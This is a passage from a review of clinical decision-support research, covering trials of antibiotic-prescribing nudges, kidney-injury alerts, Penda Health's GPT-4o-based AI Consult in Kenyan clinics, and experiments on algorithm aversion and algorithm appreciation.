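- Peer comparison: a monthly email compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the colleagues who had the lowest.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* covers the year after the researchers withdrew all three. The percentages are the shares of these visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription.

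| | Start | Month 18 | Fall beyond the control group's | Following year, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | | 14.2% to 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points | 7.4% to 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 6.1% to 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 4.8% to 6.3% |

(The last column comes from a separate analysis with its own adjustments, so its starting values differ a little from those at month 18.)

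Prescribing in the control group fell by 11 percentage points, with only education, a long-term trend and perhaps clinicians' awareness of being studied to explain it. Without that group, written justification would have seemed to reduce prescribing by 18 points, although it accounted for only about 7. In an earlier pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of them.

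In the main trial, written justification and peer comparison had statistically significant effects, but suggested alternatives did not. The estimated reductions for peer comparison and suggested alternatives were almost equal, at 5.2 and 5.0 points, and the confidence interval for alternatives ran from a reduction of 7.8 points to an increase of 0.1. The trial therefore does not show that offering an alternative is useless. Doctors' choice of diagnosis may also have affected the results, because recording pneumonia instead of bronchitis would have removed a visit from the count.

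A typed reason mattered for antibiotics but not for warfarin, most likely because the antibiotic prescribers seldom had a good one to give. They knew the guideline, and it fitted nearly all of these patients. A doctor who gives a painkiller to someone on warfarin may have weighed the risk and can easily defend the choice. Colleagues could also read the antibiotic prescribers' reasons in the patient's record, while override reasons usually sit unread in a log. In addition, the antibiotic prescribers had volunteered for the study. No trial has varied these factors one at a time.

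The effect of written justification faded quickly. When the prompts ended, prescribing in that group was 8.1 percentage points below the control group's, but a year later it was only 1.6 points below. Peer comparison kept more of its advantage, which shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5, and was the only intervention still significantly better than control. Follow-up lasted only that one year. The researchers suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts disappeared from the screen, whereas the peer comparison emails had never been part of the ordering process. Peer comparison may also have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' self-image. Debra Goff, a pharmacist who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and don't want to be low performers.

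### An accurate alert that did not help

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert that told doctors when a patient had acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in kidney function. The condition affects roughly 15% of hospital patients and greatly raises their risk of death, but it causes no symptoms of its own, and fewer than half of cases appear in the patient's record. Many hospitals had therefore introduced alerts for it, assuming that doctors who noticed the condition would treat it better.

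The trial covered 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island over 22 months. The software checked each patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the level had risen enough, the software randomly assigned the patient to an alert or to usual care. The alert popped up whenever anyone who could write orders opened the patient's chart, and kept returning until that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. Either response silenced it for 48 hours. The alert linked to blood tests, urine tests and kidney imaging but did not recommend a treatment.

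This alert was much more accurate than drug alerts usually are. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, all because of laboratory errors. The alert also had some effect on doctors, who recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group compared with 63.0% under usual care, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% compared with 34.8%. They requested a kidney specialist equally often in both groups.

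Patients did no better with the alerts. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse stage of kidney injury. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.93 to 1.13, so a reduction of more than about 7% is unlikely, let alone the 20% that Wilson and colleagues had hoped for.

The result makes more sense given that acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. A doctor who believed the alert therefore often had no obvious next step, like the team with the breathing-tube prediction. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* summarises an earlier trial of a similar alert at the University of Pennsylvania, which also found no benefit among about 2,400 patients.

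### Deaths at two hospitals

Combining the hospitals' results obscured a worrying difference between them. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients in the alert group died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 under usual care (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group than under usual care.

This subgroup result is better supported than most. Subgroup results are often flukes, because dividing a trial in enough ways will eventually produce a large difference. But Wilson and colleagues had decided to compare the hospitals before alerts began at either of the two in question, and the probability of so large a difference in deaths by chance was 0.003. The death rate in the usual-care group also doesn't seem to have been unusually low, since the rate for such patients at these hospitals two years earlier was also 8.6%.

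There are also good reasons for doubt. The researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals, but they decided to group them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. The comparison rests on 765 patients and 92 deaths, and adjusting for initial differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. Across the whole trial, 8.9% of patients died in each arm. If the alert caused deaths at two hospitals, it therefore probably prevented some at the other four, where 7.9% of patients died with the alert and 9.0% without it. Few people would accept on this evidence that the alert saved lives, although the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it caused deaths.

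The bigger problem is that no one has identified how the alert could have caused the deaths. Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids had overloaded patients' circulation, whether drugs or specialist consultations had contributed, and whether staff at these hospitals were overwhelmed by other alerts. None of these explained the deaths, although with so few deaths the analysis could have missed a real cause. The researchers also suggest that the alert distracted staff from more urgent care, that doctors felt legally obliged to act, or that smaller hospitals lack some of the safeguards that catch mistakes elsewhere. But across the trial, the alert changed any one kind of care for only a few patients in every hundred. To cause seven extra deaths per hundred patients, it would have had to affect care at these two hospitals far more than it did across the trial.

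Wilson and colleagues describe the finding somewhat inconsistently. They call it hypothesis-generating, but also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". The first description seems right. The deaths are only weak evidence that the alert caused them, but they are a strong reason to run another trial at hospitals of this kind.

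That trial never happened. The group planned to extend its test of a new alert to the two non-teaching hospitals after an interim check for harm at the teaching hospitals. The check found no harm, but the ethics board refused the extension.

### Alerts about specific drugs

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested an alert meant to be less vague than the old one. The trial enrolled 5,060 patients with acute kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that can affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs (renin-angiotensin inhibitors) and acid reducers (proton pump inhibitors). The alert named the drug, showed the trend in the patient's creatinine and linked to the screen where the doctor could stop the order.

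Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the usual-care group. The combined rate of death, dialysis and worsening injury was 23.1% with the alert and 25.3% without. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The results for each kind of drug are more informative:

| Drug | Stopped with alert | Stopped under usual care |
|---|---|---|
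| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 71% | 62% |
| Acid reducers | 22% | 17% |

The case for stopping is strongest for the painkillers, but most doctors were already stopping them, so the alert could change little. It changed prescribing most for the blood pressure drugs, where experts disagree about whether stopping helps, and patients taking those drugs did no better with the alert. Only patients on acid reducers had significantly fewer bad outcomes, 27% with the alert and 31% without.

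Simple arithmetic shows why such trials so often disappoint. Leaving side effects aside,

improvement in outcomes = extra share of patients whose care changes × average benefit of the change

Suppose an alert leads doctors to stop a drug for 5 more patients in every 100, and stopping it lowers each of those patients' risk of a bad outcome by 10 percentage points, which would be a large effect. The average risk across the whole group then falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points. The researchers had designed their trial to detect an improvement of 3.6 points.

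The same arithmetic casts doubt on the acid-reducer result. The alert led doctors to stop the drug for about 5 extra patients in 100. If those patients had the usual 31% risk and stopping the drug removed it completely, outcomes would improve by about 1.5 percentage points, but the observed difference was 4. Most of that difference must have come from chance or from something else that doctors did after the alert. Wilson and colleagues attribute only about 11% of the effect to stopping the drug.

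Other studies of kidney alerts show a similar gap between care and outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports a randomised trial in China that combined an alert with a set of recommended measures. Doctors diagnosed acute kidney injury much more often and treated it more actively, but patients' kidneys recovered no better. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury progressed less often in the alert groups.

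### Which alerts help patients

An alert can fail because doctors don't change what they do, or because the change doesn't help patients. The alert that required a reason for prescribing a painkiller with warfarin did not change prescribing. The first kidney alert led to slightly more tests and fluids, which had no proven benefit. The hard stop changed care a great deal, probably for the better for most patients, but it had side effects for patients who needed both drugs. Antibiotics for bronchitis were an easier target because nearly every prescription that doctors dropped was unnecessary.

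An alert should therefore do most good where an effective treatment exists, doctors often fail to give it and few patients have a good reason to go without. Severe heart valve disease fits this description. Patel, Stiver and colleagues note that doctors frequently undertreat it even though effective therapies exist. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) reports on a trial at 35 US hospitals, in which software detected significant narrowing of the aortic valve or leakage of the mitral valve and sent the clinician a message with recommendations for care. More patients received timely evaluation and treatment, even though the message went to an inbox and did not block the clinician from doing anything.

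Decision support with a well-chosen target can still fail to change what doctors do. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of software for chronic kidney disease at 30 primary care centres in China, with 3,390 patients. Over six months, the software improved neither doctors' behaviour nor patients' outcomes. Kidney specialists had trained the doctors in both groups, which may have left less for the software to improve.

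Recent attempts to reword alerts using behavioural science have had mixed results, even for the same task of taking older people off drugs that may do them more harm than good. In a trial that *JAMA* published in January 2026, prompts of this kind significantly increased the rate at which doctors stopped such drugs, though Consultant360 notes that the trial ran at a single academic centre. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examines a trial that found no effect, even though its designers had interviewed clinicians, held a design workshop and put the recommended options at the top of the list. In a pilot at two clinics, adherence to a guideline for older adults with diabetes had risen by about 5 percentage points, but the improvement did not appear in the full trial. Like the antibiotic pilot, this was a small early study, which can rarely separate the effect of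 a prompt from that of other changes during the study.

Researchers are now combining justification prompts with machine learning. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial in which software predicts which patients are at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. The prompt asking for a written reason appears only when a doctor treating one of these patients starts a new opioid, orders a high dose or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine sedative. This restriction should keep the number of prompts down. The prompt will help these patients only if their doctors can offer them a safer way to treat their pain.

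## A language model assistant in Kenyan clinics

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can read a clinician's free-text notes and comment on the whole visit, unlike the fixed rules behind drug alerts. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used one since February 2024. Its assistant, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the clinician the reply.

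Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and then spent a year as a supervised intern. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe on their own, for patients of every age. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. Clinical officers say they value a good second opinion, but at first they often didn't act on one.

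### Advice on request

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button during the visit and choose what kind of feedback to get. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an early audit of 100 of the tool's replies. Penda's quality team rated 85 of them good or outstanding, 14 neutral and none harmful, and could not assess the last because the visit had too few notes. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors found many cases in which clinicians had not heeded correct, actionable feedback.

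Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, looked for the reasons through interviews, observation and group discussions with 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the first eight months, as training and support from colleagues eased early fears among staff that the tool would replace them. Even then, clinicians might not ask for advice if a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in any tool that waits for a request, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to make one.

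Clinicians who did ask had several reasons not to follow the reply. It sometimes recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya, or tests clinics like theirs seldom do. Some of its advice, for example on fluids for dehydration, differed from the Kenyan protocol. Four people said it had misidentified medicines, in one case mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Replies could also arrive late or not at all when the network was down. Clinicians asked for a one-paragraph summary in 61% of requests and for the full reply of several paragraphs in 15%.

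None of this showed in the ratings. Clinicians rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, comparing clinicians' notes before and after the advice. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the full reply. They considered 86% of the replies helpful, but in 62% of the visits the clinician changed nothing in response.

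The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, most often because of an unsuitable drug. After the advice, clinicians removed or reduced the risk in 118 of these cases. They carried on as before in 420, although the model had given helpful guidance in 362 cases. The model made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians wholly or partly adopted 67 of them. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%).

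The two percentages aren't really comparable. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then carried on as planned would count as having followed harmful advice, while good advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed course. A general reluctance to revise plans could therefore produce much of the gap, without any preference for bad advice.

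### Advice without a request

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version, which checks every visit without waiting for a click:

1. The clinician fills in a field of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications.
2. When the clinician moves on to another field, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of problems of each severity.
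3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for critical ones, is a pop-up that the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician can then change the decision, which sets off a new check, or leave it as it is.

A red alert is therefore much weaker than a hard stop, because a clinician can leave it unresolved with just a click. Yellow alerts can be ignored without even a click, but they can matter too. Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and thought he had a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart, she heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

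Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. An early version also triggered a new check each time a clinician acknowledged a red alert, so one pop-up could lead to another while the clinician was still typing. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians might begin to ignore alerts if the threshold for red was too low, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda kept red for missing vital signs but became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. Clinicians also needed the green tick, because without it they sat waiting in case an alert was on its way.

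Penda also gave up some accuracy for speed. Models that reason at length before answering may handle difficult cases better, but Penda judged that clinicians would not wait for them.

### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several of its employees are co-authors.

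The software also checked the visits of clinicians without the tool but hid the results from them, so the researchers could see how often these visits would have ended with a red alert. Their "left in red" rate is the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record came back red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next check will probably be yellow or green, so a high rate means problems are going unfixed. Like an override log, the rate does not show whether the clinician read the alert.

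At the start the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts to clinicians made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. It then made a series of changes:

- Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the system had become slow, because so many checks were running at once. Engineers brought the average response time to under three seconds.
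- Some clinicians wrote up visits late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit, before taking the next step.
- Managers and respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care.
- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, much like the peer comparison in the antibiotic trial. Many were surprised by how they ranked.

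The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The control group rules out a change in the patients as the cause, but it can't show which of Penda's changes worked, because they all happened over the same few weeks. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that clinicians had ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were, which would favour coaching as the explanation. But the alerts had also been slow and, early on, not reliably visible, and coaching can't get clinicians to respond to alerts they haven't seen.

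The rate can fall because clinicians fix more problems after an alert, or because they trigger fewer alerts. Both seem to have happened. The share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and stayed at 45–50% without it. Fewer first alerts could account for 10 to 15 points of the final 20-point gap. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have been learning what to write to keep the screen green. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it.

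To check whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much rarer errors were in the group with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March, during the push |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
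| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were clear only after the push began. However, the intervals for the two periods overlap, so the evidence that the push reduced errors is weaker than the evidence that it reduced unresolved alerts. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

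These reductions are relative to a very high error rate. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that reviewers found such errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Either care at Penda was often poor or the reviewers were strict. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

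The ratings suggest that the colours tracked treatment errors. Reviewers found such errors in 68% of visits whose treatment plan ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. Their ratings of the choice of tests, though, did not differ by colour. Reviewers also found no treatment error in about a third of the plans left in red. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep a pill down. The best tenth of clinicians got their rate of visits ending in red down to zero, and for some of them that may have meant giving in to an alert that was wrong. A clinic that rewards people for clearing alerts should expect some of them to follow wrong ones.

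### Unheeded alerts and harm

Penda's staff file a report when a patient suffers harm that may be related to care, or narrowly escapes it. They filed 12 during the study, seven for patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five for other patients. In three of the seven, the tool had issued a red or yellow alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it.

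One of these patients was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues write that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases, but this may not have been one of them, because the infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

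In three of the five reports from the control group, the software had also generated red alerts but hidden them. One of these reports concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who died after the visit. The model had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The investigators found no case in either group where the model's advice had caused harm.

These warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In the group with the tool, several thousand visits ended with a red warning but only a handful of reports followed, so visible harm after an unheeded warning was rare, as it is with drug alerts.

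### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, Penda and outside researchers began a trial at all 16 of its clinics to test whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Three of its authors work at Penda, and two of them hold stock options in the company. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 of their patients, and phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which clinical officers had used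 the tool. Failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinician and the clinic, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the control group, while Umoja 1 contributed more to the control group. NPR describes the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that fell short of statistical significance. The trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1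 more.

The panel also examined 1,000 of the model's outputs that had come with a red alert. It rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. That figure is easy to misread as a share of the refusals, but it covers all 1,000 cases:

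| What the clinician did | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

In most of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed only part of the advice. A red alert often contains several recommendations. In an example that OpenAI published, a patient had tonsillitis and a blood test showing anaemia, and the model advised the clinician to reconsider the diagnosis, look for the cause, consider iron studies and include the anaemia in the treatment plan. A clinician who diagnosed the anaemia but ordered no further tests would have followed only part of this advice. The panel seems to have thought that clinicians should usually have followed the rest as well.

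It approved only 18 of the 232 outright refusals. In the Seoul emergency department, by contrast, reviewers had approved nearly all the overrides, because most of the alerts there were wrong for the patient. Clinicians at Penda showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, rejecting 17 of the 42 unsafe outputs (40%) and 206 of the 918 sound ones (22%). But they still rejected about 12 sound outputs for every unsafe one.

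The true share of mistaken refusals is probably somewhat lower than the panel's figures, because reviewers working from records can't see reasons the clinician never wrote down, such as a drug that was out of stock or a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Interviews about the first version suggest that such reasons were real, although Penda had since added more local guidance to the model's instructions.

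### Better notes without better outcomes

The panel also rated the notes of 2,000 visits and preferred those written with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Several explanations for the lack of a clear benefit to patients could be true at once.

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They say that failures were rarer than expected, but the control group's rate was the 2% they had planned for. The problem was that they assumed too large an effect. In the first study, the tool reduced treatment errors by about 13%. If failures fell in the same proportion, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.75%, or 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, while the trial was designed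 to detect 10 fewer. With the same statistical power and the same allowance for differences between clinicians, detecting the smaller effect would take roughly 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

Failures are rare partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If reviewers find treatment errors in half of all visits and treatment fails in one visit out of 50, most of those errors cause no detectable harm within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial's measure could also miss benefits. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, his cold might well have cleared up within 14 days,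 and the visit could have counted as a success.

How patients feel is no better a guide. In the first study, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said a week later that they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because some of them had wanted the drug.

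Partial adherence would also have diluted any benefit. Penda had used coaching and rankings to get clinicians to act on alerts in the first study, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool because the researchers wanted to test it in ordinary conditions. The control group was also strong. Penda regularly audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, and earlier automatic reminders, combined with other improvements, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from AI Consult, since clinics across the network had used the on-request version the year before.

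The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the records that the panel judged. The trial found little change in the particular decisions it measured. Clinicians with the tool were no better at using antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or referring malnourished children to a nutritionist, although some of these patient groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

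A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, gives this worry some support. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues gave health workers feedback from a language model, and the workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans made with the model's help, but physicians at the clinics who saw the same patients in person found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Abaluck and colleagues point out that a review of records, the method of the first Kenyan study, mainly tests whether a record is internally consistent. Neither a record review nor a model that reads only the record can reveal a symptom that the clinician missed or chose not to write down.

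## Laboratory experiments on advice from algorithms

When a clinical officer in Nairobi leaves a red alert unresolved, it is hard to tell whether she distrusts the software, gives little weight to any advice, or has a good reason to disagree. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations. Researchers can give two groups the same advice, tell one group that it comes from a person and the other that it comes from a computer, and compare how closely each group follows it. They know the right answer and can make sure that participants have no private information. But most participants are students or online volunteers, and the decisions hardly affect their lives.

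### Statistical prediction and human judgement

The worry that people neglect good algorithms is much older than chatbots. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical forecasts were more accurate. A 2000 review of 136 studies found them 10% more accurate on average. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarises this research and uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based formula or rule, so a weighted sum of test scores would count.

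If a formula predicts better than a person who has the same information, that person should usually adopt its forecast. People often don't, but Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that they tend to give too little weight to human advice too, so underusing a formula's forecast doesn't by itself show that they object to algorithms. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the weight people gave to an algorithm's prediction depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own forecast. People who weigh advice this way will underuse an excellent algorithm and overuse a poor one, whatever they think of algorithms in general.

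To demonstrate algorithm aversion, an experiment has to compare people's reliance on an algorithm with their reliance on a human whose advice is no better.

### After the model makes a mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues made this comparison in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and forecast how well real former students had done relative to their classmates, using application data such as test scores and work experience. They learned that the admissions office had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

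Before the forecasts that counted, one group practised on 15 applicants and saw how accurate their own forecasts were. Another group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results. A third group saw both, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

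In the practice round, the model's average error was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants, and in the paid round it would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

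This model was not very accurate. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so guessing 50 for every student would miss by about 25 on average. The model did slightly better than that, and the participants did slightly worse. It is understandable that they lost confidence in the model, but switching to their own less accurate estimates was still a mistake.

But the effect also appeared with a good model. In two further experiments, people estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model missed by about 4 ranks and the participants by more than 8. In the larger of these experiments, with 1,036 people, those who had seen the model beat them were still less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform. (In the smaller one, this particular difference was not statistically significant.)

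People's attachment to their own judgement explains only part of this. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and again those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. They still chose the model more often than participants in the first experiment, who were choosing between the model's forecasts and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. One likely reason is that people think humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to a rule.

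### Forecasts that people can adjust

If people dislike a model because they can't step in when it looks wrong, letting them adjust its forecasts a little might make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast high-school students' scores on a mathematics test. Participants learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between using the model and using their own forecasts. Each group had different rules about changing the model's forecasts. A second experiment repeated this with the airline task. The table shows what share of each group chose the model.

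| What people could do with the model's 20 forecasts | Test scores | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, or 5 ranks | 76% | 75% |
| Overrule up to 10 of them completely | 73% | 77% |

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a third experiment, 71% chose it when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't do much to correct a model that typically misses by 17.5, so people seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecast than about being able to fix it. Those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average.

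Forecasts became more accurate mainly because more people used the model. The adjustments themselves can make forecasts worse. In the airline task, people who could completely overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than people who could change nothing, even though far more of them chose the model. Letting people adjust every forecast slightly is therefore safer than letting them change some forecasts freely. The benefit also seems to last. In a fourth experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts kept their confidence in it after it made errors and were more willing to go on using it.

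Some participants in the first two experiments saw the model's forecast each time and could use it as much or as little as they liked. They made significantly smaller errors than people who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. Some of the apparent aversion may come from asking people to give up their own judgement entirely.

This remedy suits forecasts and drug doses, which a person can adjust slightly. It is less useful when an alert tells a doctor not to combine two drugs, because the doctor can only follow the alert or override it.

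### The opposite result

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This challenged the idea that people prefer human judgement. Participants favoured the algorithm's advice without knowing how the algorithm worked, though they still gave too little weight to advice in general.

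Much of the conflict between the findings of Logg and colleagues and those of Dietvorst and colleagues comes from what each team asked people to do. Suppose someone gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and her own estimate 0.6, but would give another person's advice a weight of only 0.3. Logg and colleagues compared the weights people gave to the two kinds of advice, so by their test she appreciates algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. She would probably choose her own because she gives it more weight, so she would appear averse to algorithms even though her opinion of them hadn't changed.

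The other difference is whether people saw the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people in the control group were more confident in the model than in themselves, which resembles algorithm appreciation. People who had seen the model's errors did not show this preference. The two sets of results are compatible if people start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and quickly lower it when they see mistakes. If so, doctors would quickly lose confidence in hospital alerts, because they see the alerts make mistakes every day.

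### Averages over hundreds of experiments

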